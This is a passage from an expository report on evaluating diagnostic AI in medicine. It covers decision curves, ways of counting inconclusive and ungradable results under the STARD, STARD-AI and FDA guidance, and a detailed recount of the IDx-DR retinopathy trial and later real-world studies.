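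The reply convincingly defends using a threshold, but it doesn't settle who should choose it. The range for ADNEX came from clinicians, and patients might weigh a bigger operation differently. Researchers could also choose a range in which their own model performs best. Vickers and colleagues say that using the curve to choose the best threshold is a fundamental misunderstanding, and that researchers should work out the reasonable range first. Publishing that range in the study protocol would let readers check that they did.

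*Decision curve analysis revisited* (2011) points out that the size of the difference between two models depends on whether one counts the benefit to treated or to untreated patients, but the ranking of the models stays the same. At 10%, B's lead over A is equivalent to either five more cancers found or 45 fewer false alarms per 1,000 patients. A report only needs to state which unit it uses.

ADNEX's net benefit of 0.443 has a confidence interval from 0.411 to 0.475, which includes the 0.428 for operating on everyone. But most of that width comes from chance variation in how many of the women had cancer, which raises or lowers both figures together. The informative interval would be the one for the difference between them. Vickers and colleagues argue that intervals hardly matter when choosing between options. In their example, someone hurrying home should take the bus route with the shorter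 average time, even if the difference is not statistically significant. That argument holds when both options are equally easy to adopt, but a hospital that has to buy software and train staff has good reason to ask how sure the gain is. Vickers and colleagues accept that intervals can help to show whether more research is needed.

Patients also differ in what they want, so a doctor may use a low threshold for a young parent whose main fear is cancer and a higher one for an older patient who wants to avoid procedures. Vickers and colleagues say that if one model has the highest net benefit across the whole reasonable range, doctors can use it whatever the patient prefers. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both default strategies at every threshold from 5% to 40%. If the curves cross within the range, as those of A and B do, neither model is best for everyone.

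Some researchers prefer to average net benefit over a range of thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that the Brier score is a weighted average of rescaled net benefit over all thresholds, including ones no doctor would use, and proposes averaging only over relevant ones, such as 5% to 20%. In *The continuous net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026) warn that the area under a net benefit curve assumes that finding a true case benefits every patient equally. They imagine a group with a threshold of 10% for whom treatment hardly matters, and a frail group with a threshold of 11% for whom it is a matter of life or death. A simple average would count both groups equally. Their alternative weights each threshold by how much is at stake, but someone must also supply those weights.

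Even without averaging, a decision curve assumes that the model performs equally well in patients with different thresholds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine how a curve for a whole population can lead to the wrong conclusion when subgroups value the outcomes differently, in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*. This could well happen with ADNEX, because Barreñada and colleagues found lower sensitivity and higher specificity before the menopause than after it, and younger women who hope to have children may have more to lose from extensive surgery. A study of ADNEX should therefore show separate decision curves for women before and after the menopause, each with its own range of thresholds.

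## The rules for counting inconclusive results

ADNEX gives every woman a probability, so a threshold always produces a positive or negative result. Other software gives some patients neither, as qXR did for one in ten at the health centre in Maputo. For some conventional tests, up to 40% of results are inconclusive, according to EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, a page that explains one item of the STARD checklist. How researchers count these patients can change a test's published specificity from 83% to almost 100%.

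### Failed tests and doubtful answers

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, start from a classification that Simel and colleagues proposed in 1987. It has three kinds of inconclusive result:

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterpretable | The test did not meet the minimum standard for an adequate test | A urine sample overgrown with bacteria on its way to the laboratory |
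| Intermediate | The result is stronger evidence of disease than a negative one, but weaker than a positive one | A level of 167 to 462 ng/L in a blood test for heart failure |
| Indeterminate | The result leaves the probability of disease where it was | A score between 0.1 and 0.5 from qXR in Uganda |

The last two definitions use the likelihood ratio, the share of ill patients who get a certain result divided by the share of healthy patients who get it. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The qXR example comes from the estimates for the Ugandan screening programme. About 10.8% of the people with tuberculosis and 11.2% of those without it scored between the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, which gives a ratio of 0.96.

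The categories overlap because a score can be in the middle of the scale and also be worthless as evidence. Researchers also use the terms loosely. The STARD checklist, for example, uses "indeterminate" for every result that is neither positive nor negative, including failed tests.

Shinkins and colleagues therefore add a simpler division of inconclusive results. A result is invalid if the test failed or nobody recorded an answer, and valid if the test worked but the answer was unclear. A contaminated urine culture is invalid, and repeating it will probably produce an answer. A heart failure test result of 300 ng/L is valid but inconclusive. Repeating the test should produce about 300 again, so the doctor needs a different test. Similarly, a blurred retinal photograph is invalid, while a chatbot's noncommittal answer is valid but inconclusive.

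Invalid results don't distort a study's estimates if they are unrelated to the disease, but often they are related. Ayad and colleagues, cited by Shinkins and colleagues, used ultrasound to examine the structure of the aortic valve in patients about to have it replaced. Whether an image was readable was related to how much calcium had built up on the valve, so dropping the unreadable images would have changed the mix of valves in the study.

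### The three-by-two table

Simel proposes adding a row to the two-by-two table for valid inconclusive results. Shinkins and colleagues demonstrate this with a study by Blick and colleagues of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, in patients from a hospital clinic for people with blood in their urine. The last column is calculated from the counts.

| Scan result | Bladder cancer | No bladder cancer | Share with cancer |
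|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 | 99.2% |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 | 9.0% |
| Negative | 8 | 497 | 1.6% |

An inconclusive scan had a likelihood ratio of 0.40, far below that of a positive scan (over 500) but above that of a negative one (0.07). About 20% of all 747 patients had cancer, so an inconclusive scan roughly halved the probability of cancer. These results were intermediate by Simel's definitions, and it would be a mistake to treat them as uninformative.

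Simel and colleagues put failed tests in the same row as ambiguous results. Shinkins and colleagues keep failed tests out of the table and ask researchers to list them separately, with their causes and the patients' disease status. That seems better, because a hospital can reduce failures with better equipment or training but cannot do much about a scan that is clear but still ambiguous.

Blick and colleagues excluded five technical failures after concluding that they were unrelated to disease. Five patients are too few to reveal a modest relationship, but they are also too few to change the results much. (The paper describes them as five of the 747, although the table already contains 747 valid results.)

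### Five ways to count the middle row

The scan's accuracy depends on where the 111 inconclusive patients go:

| The 111 patients are | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 94.2% (130/138) | 99.8% (497/498) | 99.2% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Counted as positive | 94.6% (140/148) | 83.0% (497/599) | 57.9% | 98.4% | 85.3% |
| Counted as negative | 87.8% (130/148) | 99.8% (598/599) | 99.2% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
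| Counted as errors | 87.8% (130/148) | 83.0% (497/599) | 56.0% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| Counted as correct | 94.6% (140/148) | 99.8% (598/599) | 99.3% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

**Leaving them out.** Shinkins and colleagues call this approach "unfortunately common" and see few cases that justify it. In the bottom row, leaving out the inconclusive scans gives almost the same figures as assuming that the scan would have been right about every one of them. But the radiologists could not classify these patients' scans, so near-perfect accuracy is less plausible for them than for the other patients.

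**Leaving out inconclusive results and reporting coverage.** The scan gave a clear answer for 636 of 747 patients, a coverage of 85%. Readers can see from this figure that some results are missing, but Shinkins and colleagues doubt that many will take it into account, and they note that meta-analyses usually pool only sensitivity and specificity. A single coverage figure also doesn't show that the scan gave a clear answer for 93% of the patients with cancer and 83% of those without it.

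An alternative is to divide the number of correct results by the number of all patients, including those with inconclusive results. Shinkins and colleagues call this figure "effectiveness", and for CT urography it is 84%. It equals accuracy with every inconclusive result counted as an error, so it shares accuracy's weakness when few people are ill.

Shinkins and colleagues prefer to count inconclusive results as positive when CT urography is used in place of flexible cystoscopy, an examination of the bladder with a thin camera. Patients with an inconclusive scan would need a rigid cystoscopy, as would those with a positive scan. This rule lowers the PPV from 99% to 58%, because 101 people without cancer who had inconclusive scans now count as false positives, in addition to the original one.

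As with ovarian tumours, whether the policy is sensible depends on the harms. Referring the 111 patients finds ten more cancers and leads to 101 unnecessary procedures. That is worthwhile for a doctor who would accept at least ten false alarms to find one more cancer, which means a threshold of 9% or lower. The 9% is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 16%, so the study is too small to show whether referral is worthwhile at a threshold of 10%.

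The effect can be larger on a test with several grades. Subhas and colleagues used a five-point scale to grade MRI scans for tears of the meniscus, a cartilage in the knee. According to Shinkins and colleagues, specificity in that study ranged from 47% to 94%, depending on which grades counted as positive.

**Counting them as negative.** This suits a clinic that gives patients the same care after an inconclusive result as after a negative one. Suppose doctors used the scan only to send patients with a clear tumour straight to rigid cystoscopy, and gave everyone else the flexible examination. That examination would then find the cancer in the ten patients whose scans were inconclusive, so a sensitivity of 88% would do little harm. If doctors instead sent everyone without a clear tumour home, they would miss 18 cancers, eight with negative scans and ten with inconclusive ones.

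In an intention-to-diagnose analysis, researchers keep every patient they set out to test and count inconclusive results as errors. An inconclusive result is a false negative if the patient has the disease and a false positive if not. Schuetz and colleagues proposed this in 2012 for studies of coronary CT angiography, a scan for narrowed heart arteries that sometimes produces unreadable images. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a later meta-analysis, uses the same rule and describes it as a worst-case scenario.

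No doctor could follow this rule, because it requires knowing who has the disease. Sensitivity and specificity under intention to diagnose are therefore lower limits and do not describe any clinical policy. The predictive values are even harder to interpret. CT urography has a PPV of 56% under this rule, even though 130 of the 131 patients with a positive scan had cancer.

The rule's advantage is that developers gain nothing from a classifier that returns inconclusive results for difficult patients. They can still improve the figures by making fewer results inconclusive, which is usually what a clinic wants.

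### A dispute over coronary scans

Schuetz and colleagues found 26 prospective studies that compared coronary CT with conventional angiography (an X-ray examination of the arteries through a catheter) and included unreadable CT scans. They analysed the studies in four ways: leaving the unreadable scans out, or counting them as positive, as negative or as errors. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* repeats these analyses and adds a statistical model that includes the patients with unreadable scans without counting their scans as errors.

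Counting the unreadable scans as positive necessarily lowered specificity, and counting them as negative necessarily lowered sensitivity. The new model's estimates were close to those that excluded these scans, and the intention-to-diagnose estimates were lower.

If scans fail for reasons unrelated to what they would have shown, such as a patient moving, the readable scans are a fair sample, and counting the others as errors, as intention to diagnose does, understates how well the scan distinguishes ill from healthy patients. A cardiologist with a readable scan needs the accuracy of readable scans to know how far to trust it. A hospital deciding whether to offer the scan needs to know how many patients will get the right answer, and a patient whose scan failed has not got one, whatever the reason. A report can give both the accuracy of the readable scans and the share of patients who had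 one, separately for ill and healthy people.

### The FDA's guidance

In its 2007 guidance, the FDA says that discarding equivocal results is inappropriate because the estimates will probably be biased. The usual formulas are for yes-or-no tests, so they do not directly apply to a test with a third possible answer. As one solution, the FDA suggests reporting two sets of figures, one with the equivocal results counted as positive and one with them counted as negative. It adds that this may not suit every study and recommends consulting its statisticians.

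For CT urography, the two sets would be 94.6% sensitivity with 83.0% specificity, and 87.8% sensitivity with 99.8% specificity. Each set describes a policy a clinic could adopt. The lower sensitivity (87.8%) and the lower specificity (83.0%) are the intention-to-diagnose figures, so a reader who has both sets also has the worst case.

The FDA also recommends reporting the number of ambiguous results separately for patients with and without the disease. It recommends accounting for every subject by reporting how many the researchers planned to test, tested, analysed and omitted.

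FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft guidance for companies that want to sell AI devices. It is meant to supplement the 2007 document, so the advice on equivocal results still stands. An appendix lists suitable measures for each type of output:

| Output | Measures |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Sensitivity, specificity, PPV, NPV, likelihood ratios |
| One of several risk groups | Risk before and after the test, likelihood ratios |
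| A continuous risk score | Calibration plot, ROC curve, decision curve analysis |

The list does not include overall accuracy or the MCC. For a classifier with an intermediate category, the middle row fits best because it gives each group, including the doubtful one, its own likelihood ratio. Shinkins and colleagues favour the same approach for tests that produce a number.

The draft calls for 95% confidence intervals and generally rules out a comparison based on the estimate alone as the main analysis. One way to judge a device is to compare the lower end of the interval with a goal set in advance. Suppose the goal for CT urography were a sensitivity of 85%. Counting inconclusive scans as negative gives 87.8%, but the interval runs from about 82% to 92%, so the test would fail. Companies that test several images from each patient also have to account for the similarity between those images,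 or the intervals will be too narrow.

### When software chooses its own patients

Many AI devices contain a separate quality-control program that rejects poor images before they reach the classifier. In its draft, the FDA warns that the rejected images may be difficult cases. It gives the example of two smartphone devices for a skin disease that share a classifier, one of which rejects more images. That device will seem more accurate because its hardest cases are left out of the calculation.

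To see how large the effect can be, suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and a fifth of the images in each group are hard to read. The shared classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 95% on the easy images and 60% on the hard ones. Device A rejects all the hard images, and device B rejects none.

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Images rejected | 200 | 0 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, rejected images left out | 95% | 88% |
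| Sensitivity and specificity, rejected images counted as errors | 76% | 88% |

The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected images and repeating the analysis on the assumption that the classifier would have got all of them wrong. In this example, that worst-case analysis puts B ahead of A, but it doesn't prove that B is the better product. B gives wrong answers to 80 patients with hard images, while A gives them no answer, and a patient who is told to see a dermatologist may be better off than one who is wrongly reassured. The worst-case analysis shows how much of A's lead depends on leaving out the patients whose images it rejected. Choosing between the devices also requires knowing what happens to those patients next.

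The FDA does not follow this advice consistently in its examples. The draft contains a sample public summary for an imaginary program that reads heart tracings and displays an error message if a tracing's quality is too low. The table comparing the program with an older device gives sensitivity, specificity and PPV, but not how often the error message appeared.

The draft was still not final in early October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finishing it on the B-list, the agency's second tier of priorities. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing the guidance is now among the top priorities for fiscal year 2027. Rules for generative AI are further behind, and FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper in August to collect comments on them. Even final guidance will not bind companies, which may use another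 approach if it satisfies the law.

### STARD-AI

Academic researchers are more likely to meet these questions through a journal's reporting checklist. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, adapted the STARD checklist to AI after consulting more than 240 people. The result has 40 numbered items. These bear most directly on inconclusive outputs:

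| Item | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| 7 | Criteria for including and excluding both participants and data |
| 15c | Cut-offs or result categories, the reasons for them, and whether the authors set them in advance |
| 19 | How they handled indeterminate results of the classifier or the reference standard |
| 20 | How they handled missing data on either |
| 24 | A diagram of the flow of participants |
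| 30 | A cross-tabulation of the classifier's results against the reference standard |
| 31 | Estimates of accuracy with their precision, such as 95% confidence intervals |

The study protocol *AUDIT-AI* lists Item 7 as one of four existing items that the group revised for AI. The addition of data matters because a research team can remove blurred images before the classifier runs. Those images never become inconclusive outputs, but a hospital using the software will still have blurred images.

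Item 19 has the same wording as in the 2015 checklist, which covers tests of every kind. It is unclear whether a software crash counts as an indeterminate result under item 19 or as missing data under item 20. The explanation of the 2015 checklist treats technical failures as indeterminate. The choice of heading matters little as long as authors report the number of failures and their causes.

Item 19 also covers patients whose true condition the reference standard could not establish. Such patients made up 0.1% of those in the coronary CT studies, but in the large validation of ADNEX the outcome was uncertain for 10% of the women. They would need an extra column in the table, but nobody can tell whether the classifier was right about them. Researchers can only estimate the missing outcomes or show how the results change under different assumptions.

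### How well authors comply

Shinkins and colleagues collected 22 systematic reviews, published between 2005 and 2011, that had checked studies against the STARD checklist. Of the 1,156 diagnostic studies in these reviews, 400 (35%) explicitly reported their uninterpretable, intermediate, indeterminate and missing results. The proportion in each review ranged from 0% to 66%. Some of this variation probably comes from differences between reviewers, who seldom explained what they accepted as adequate reporting. Researchers also had trouble applying a similar question in QUADAS, a tool for judging the quality of diagnostic studies.

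A study could meet the requirement by reporting that it had excluded all inconclusive results, so the 35% doesn't measure how many studies counted them sensibly.

No survey appears to have produced a comparable figure for AI studies. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022) checked how well abstracts followed the STARD rules for abstracts, but an abstract has little room to explain how researchers counted patients without an answer. STARD-AI is also too recent to audit fairly, since it appeared in September 2025 and most studies published since then were probably designed earlier.

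A completed checklist is weak evidence of good reporting because it records the page on which each item appears, not what the researchers did. In one research team's copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the entry for item 19 cites two paragraphs on data collection and labelling, and the entries for the planned sample size and the analysis of errors are blank.

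### What the rules leave open

STARD-AI does not prescribe a method for counting inconclusive results. Authors can comply with item 19 by discarding every inconclusive output and stating that they did so, although the FDA considers discarding them inappropriate. The EQUATOR Network page describes options ranging from ignoring the results to counting them all as errors, and suggests that clinical practice may guide the choice.

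Shinkins and colleagues argue that no single method is best, because the analysis should match how doctors will use the test. For example, an inconclusive CT urography scan can lead to the same care as a positive scan in one clinic and a negative scan in another. Requiring an intention-to-diagnose analysis would give both clinics the same accuracy estimates, which would not reflect how either clinic uses the test.

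But researchers who are free to choose the method can also try all five and publish the most flattering result. Item 15c requires them to distinguish cut-offs set in advance from those they explored later, but Item 19 has no such requirement for the counting rule. The FDA's draft is stricter and calls for companies to fix the whole analysis plan before the study starts. Academic researchers could do the same by putting the rule in a published protocol.

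The rules also set no minimum coverage. A classifier that gives a result for 60% of patients, and is nearly always right about them, might be valuable if the others can easily have another test, but useless if they cannot. The Swedish breast screening trial avoided this problem by evaluating the whole procedure, including the standard readings that replaced the software when it failed. This is the most realistic way to count, but it requires following patients through the next step, which most studies of software on stored images cannot do.

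For those studies, the simplest safeguard is to publish all six counts of the three-by-two table, with the failed tests listed separately by disease status. Item 30 does not explicitly call for a row for inconclusive outputs, so authors can satisfy it with a two-by-two table that omits those patients. Readers who disagree with the authors' rule can use the six counts to apply another one.

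## Ungradable images in the trial of an autonomous eye test

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can prevent much of the resulting blindness if they find the condition early enough, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended. IDx designed its software IDx-DR to read photographs of the retina in doctors' offices with no eye specialist. In April 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. Since no specialist looks at the photographs, a patient whose images are too poor for the software leaves without an answer. The trial behind the FDA's decision provides all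 six counts of the three-by-two table, so readers can calculate how much these patients change the results.

### The trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training, then took two pictures of each eye. The software gave one of three outputs: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality.

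For the reference standard, a certified photographer took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same patients with a different camera and scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the pictures by majority vote without knowing the software's results. A patient was counted as having the disease if the worse eye showed macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) or more than mild retinopathy. IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder, but a separate company locked the software and held the results until the end.

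The researchers had discussed targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA beforehand. They reported a sensitivity of 87.2% (interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%), and wrote that the software had exceeded both targets. The sensitivity estimate did exceed its target, but its interval extends below 85%. The formal test was easier to pass, because it only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%.

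The published specificity also includes a correction, which estimates what it would have been without the extra recruitment of people with high blood sugar. The researchers began this recruitment partway through the trial to get enough patients with retinopathy. These recruits made up 319 of the 819 patients in the main analysis, and 32% of them had the disease, compared with 19% of the others. The recount below uses the uncorrected figure, 89.5%. The trial's PPV of 72.7% has no such correction, and at a prevalence of 19% it would be about 69%.

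### Four ways to count 33 patients

Of the 900 participants, 892 completed the study and 852 had a reading from the reference centre. The software gave a result for 819 of these, a coverage of 96.1%, which the paper calls "imageability". The other 33 had unusable photographs after every permitted attempt.

| Software's output | More than mild retinopathy | None or mild | Share with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
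| Detected | 173 | 65 | 72.7% |
| Insufficient quality | 10 | 23 | 30.3% |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 | 4.3% |

The trial's main analysis left out the middle row. The next table compares that choice with the three main alternatives.

| The 33 patients are | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% (173/198) | 89.5% (556/621) | 72.7% | 89.0% | 0.73 |
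| Counted as referred | 88.0% (183/208) | 86.3% (556/644) | 67.5% | 86.7% | 0.69 |
| Counted as negative | 83.2% (173/208) | 89.9% (579/644) | 72.7% | 88.3% | 0.70 |
| Counted as errors | 83.2% (173/208) | 86.3% (556/644) | 66.3% | 85.6% | 0.65 |

The second row matches what should happen to the patient. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, the product comes with warnings that clinics should retest or refer anyone without a result immediately. The 33 had already been retested, so the only remaining option was referral. A clinic should therefore expect a specificity of about 86%, not 90%. In the trial, this policy would have sent 88 people without the disease to an eye specialist instead of 65, about a third more.

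Counting the 33 people as negative treats them as if the clinic had sent them home. Accuracy and the MCC are both slightly higher under that policy than under referral, although it would leave ten people with undetected disease. Referral finds those ten and requires 23 extra eye examinations, or 2.3 per case found. Few doctors would hesitate to accept that, particularly as people with diabetes are supposed to have regular eye examinations anyway.

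Counting the 33 ungradable cases as errors gives the lower limits. Sensitivity would then be 83.2%, below the 85% target, but its confidence interval (77.5% to 87.6%) would still have ruled out 75%.

A referral rule has its own weakness, because rejecting more patients can raise sensitivity. A program that rejected every photograph would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. A report of the 88.0% sensitivity should therefore include the specificity and the coverage.

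### Whether a bad photograph is a warning sign

The test gave an ungradable result for 10 of 208 people with the disease (4.8%) and 23 of 644 without it (3.6%), a likelihood ratio of about 1.35. Before the test, a participant had a 24% chance of having the disease. An ungradable result raised that chance to 30%, while a positive result, with a likelihood ratio of 8.2, raised it to 73%.

With only 33 such patients, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.65 to 2.8, so the trial cannot show whether disease is more or less likely when a photograph is ungradable. The counts also differ between the published documents. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022) reproduces a later summary, in which the company reanalysed the same trial to support a software update. The disease counts for that document are calculated from its worst-case figures.

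| Document | Ungradable | With disease | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial paper, 2018 | 33 of 852 | 10 | 1.35 |
| FDA decision summary, 2018 | 38 of 857 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Company's summary for the update, 2022 | 31 of 850 | 5 | 0.6 |

The FDA's summary also gives the figure of 33 elsewhere. Moving five patients from one group to another is enough to change the ratio from above 1 to below 1. This doesn't weaken the case for referral, because even 5 cases in 31 people is a 16% chance of disease, about four times the risk after a negative result.

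### The 40 patients without a reference reading

Another 40 participants completed the study but had no finished grading from the reading centre, so they fit neither column of the table.

Abràmoff and colleagues estimated the worst-case effect of this by assuming that the software was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity then fell to 80.7% (interval 76.7% to 84.2%) and specificity to 89.8% (85.9% to 92.7%), which they considered enough to pass the formal test. The specificity must include the correction for extra recruitment, because a worst case cannot be better than the 89.5% the trial observed. The sensitivity matches 16 more missed patients, or 173 found out of 214. An interval calculated directly from those counts is about 75.0% to 85.5%, so the software would have barely passed.

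The FDA's summary gives the same two percentages but describes a different assumption, that everyone without a reading (35 people, by its count) had the disease.

No published analysis combines the two groups. If the 33 ungradable patients also count as errors, sensitivity falls to 173/224, or 77%, with an interval from about 71% to 82%, so the trial would not have ruled out a sensitivity of 75%. This assumption is far too harsh to give a realistic estimate, but it shows that the conclusion about sensitivity depended partly on the 73 people (8% of those who completed the study) whom the main analysis left out.

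Even completed readings were sometimes wrong. The thickness scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 participants, but the readers had recognised it in only six of them from photographs. When Abràmoff and colleagues added the scans to the reference standard, the test's sensitivity was 85.9%.

### Who could not be analysed

The paper compares the 73 people with the 819 in the main analysis. Turning its figures around gives the share of each group that was lost:

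| Group | Completed the study | Not analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 604 | 38 (6.3%) |
| 65 or older | 288 | 35 (12.2%) |
| White | 557 | 34 (6.1%) |
| Black | 265 | 34 (12.8%) |
| Clear or artificial lens | 772 | 38 (4.9%) |
| Clouded lens (cataract), or lens not gradable | 120 | 35 (29.2%) |

Older people and Black participants were about twice as likely to drop out of the analysis as younger people and White participants, and people with a clouded lens were six times as likely as those without one. Abràmoff and colleagues report only the lens difference as statistically significant. But calculations from the table show that a gap as large as the one between age groups, or between Black participants and everyone else, would arise by chance less than one time in 200. Abràmoff and colleagues compared mean ages, which may explain part of the disagreement.

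These figures combine the 33 people whose photographs the software rejected with the 40 whose reference reading was missing, so they do not show whom the software could not grade. The lens category is also flawed because it includes people whose lens nobody could grade, and an eye that is hard to photograph for one purpose is probably hard to photograph for another. A report should give this breakdown separately for rejected photographs and missing reference readings.

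The software's accuracy did not differ significantly by race or lens status, but that comparison leaves out people who got no result. A clinic with many elderly patients should expect a higher rate of referrals for bad photographs than the 4% average.

### How the trial reached 96%

IDx-DR contains two programs. The first checks the photographs for focus, colour, exposure and field of view, and reports within seconds whether they are good enough. If they are, the second checks them for disease. If the photographs failed, the operator learned whether the problem was the quality or the part of the retina shown, and could retake them while the patient was still in the chair. After three failed attempts, the operator gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils and had up to three more attempts.

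The 2022 summary and the trial paper together show what each step contributed:

| Stage | Patients with a result (of 850) |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 533 (62.7%) |
| Up to three attempts without drops | about 626 (74%) |
| Up to three more attempts with drops | 819 (96.4%) |

Eye drops accounted for most of the reduction in ungradable results, and nearly a quarter of the patients with a result needed them. Without drops or retakes, the same software, cameras and staff would have given no result for more than a third of the participants.

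In a smaller test of consistency, operators took ten sets of photographs of each of 24 of the participants. The software rejected five of the 240 sets, all from the same person. This suggests that some eyes are hard to photograph whoever holds the camera, so the patients who remain ungradable after several attempts are not a random sample.

The 2022 update replaced the quality-checking program. On the trial's photographs, the new version rejected 41 patients at the final stage and the old one rejected 31. With rejected patients left out, the new version looks slightly better, with a sensitivity of 87.7% against 87.4% and a specificity of 90.1% against 89.5%. With rejected patients counted as errors, it looks slightly worse, with a sensitivity of 84.2% against 85.2% and a specificity of 85.5% against 85.9%. All the differences are small enough to be chance, but they are in the direction that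 the FDA's draft guidance warns about, where a stricter quality check makes the classifier behind it look more accurate.

The summary gives a worst case and a best case for each version, which is more than many papers do. It does not give results for a policy of referring every patient with ungradable images, but these are the same as the best-case sensitivity and the worst-case specificity. For the new version, they are 88.2% and 85.5%.

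### The same software without drops or retakes

Two studies from a specialist diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, show the effect of leaving out those steps. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) tested IDx-DR on 1,716 patients, none of whom had eye drops before the photographs. As the reference standard, an ophthalmologist examined every patient through widened pupils. The staff could not take a full set of photographs of 133 patients (7.8%), and the software rejected those of another 438 (25.5%), so only two-thirds of the patients had a result.

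The counts, rebuilt from the published percentages, show how much the choice of rule matters when so many patients have no answer.

| The 571 patients without a result are | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90.2% (165/183) | 83.0% (798/962) |
| Counted as referred | 94.2% (295/313) | 56.9% (798/1,403) |
| Counted as errors | 52.7% (165/313) | 56.9% (798/1,403) |

Poschkamp and colleagues model a screening programme that sends everyone without a result to an ophthalmologist. Under that policy, IDx-DR would miss 18 of the 313 people with disease, though a reader could conclude from their abstract, which gives the 52.7% as the sensitivity among all patients, that it would miss nearly half. The main drawback is that the programme would send 900 of the 1,716 patients to an ophthalmologist, including 441 without referable disease who would be referred only because they had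 no result.

The likelihood ratio of having no result was 1.32 in Karlsburg, almost the same as in the trial paper. The interval, from 1.13 to 1.54, is much narrower than the trial's because 571 patients had no result. A missing result was a weak sign of disease, at least in this hospital.

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, looked for the causes in 875 patients from the same hospital, many of whom are probably also in the larger study. The software gave a result for 63.4% of them, close to the 62.7% at the first attempt in the American trial. Hunfeld and colleagues did not allow eye drops, or new photographs after a rejection, because they wanted to imitate a busy clinic and avoid the risk that drops set off acute glaucoma, a sudden rise in eye pressure. They acknowledge that this is rare and cite a study in which it happened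 to two of 6,760 people.

Small pupils were a major reason for ungradable images. Among patients whose smaller pupil measured less than 3 mm, only 32% had a result. Patients with a result were 46 years old on average, and those whose photographs the software rejected were 61. The software rejected the photographs of 61% of patients with a cataract that blocked the view into the right eye. Staff could not take a usable set of photographs of 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients, which fits a likelihood ratio above 1 for an ungradable result.

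The rate of unusable images also depended on who held the camera. One nurse failed to get any image from 15.8% of her patients, compared with 3.3% for another. A medical student's rate of rejected photographs fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of 196 days.

The software's quality check was probably at most slightly too strict. In the larger study, an ophthalmologist looking at the same photographs could grade 70.9% of the patients, compared with 66.7% for the software.

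Poschkamp and colleagues also tested Thirona's RetCAD, which scores even photographs that it marks as poor. At the manufacturer's threshold, it needed only 369 referrals but missed 80 patients with disease. At a much lower threshold, it needed 766 referrals, 134 fewer than IDx-DR, and missed about as many patients as IDx-DR, 15 by the paper's count and 17 by its percentages. However, the researchers chose the lower threshold on the same patients they tested it on, so the advantage would probably be smaller in other patients.

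### Primary care in the United States

The trial's operators had never photographed eyes before, so inexperience alone does not explain poor results in ordinary clinics. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* describes a study at Temple University in Philadelphia, presented in 2024, of AI screening in nine primary care sites and two eye clinics. It does not name the software. In primary care, 42.5% of the photographs were ungradable, and some showed an eyelid or the curtains on the wall. In the eye clinics, where a trained ophthalmic photographer took the photographs, 14.5% were ungradable.

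All the camera operators had been trained, but the study's leader, Madelyn Class, suggested that some were rushed, out of practice or no longer interested. She concluded that clinics must keep monitoring each photographer. The medical student in Hunfeld and colleagues' study lost some skill after a long break, which supports her conclusion.

The Temple study also found that the rate of follow-up appointments was 58% in primary care and 80% in the eye clinics. Counting ungradable patients as referred assumes that they go to the specialist. If many patients with ungradable or positive results do not go, a screening programme achieves a lower sensitivity than the one in the referral row of the table.

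### Thailand

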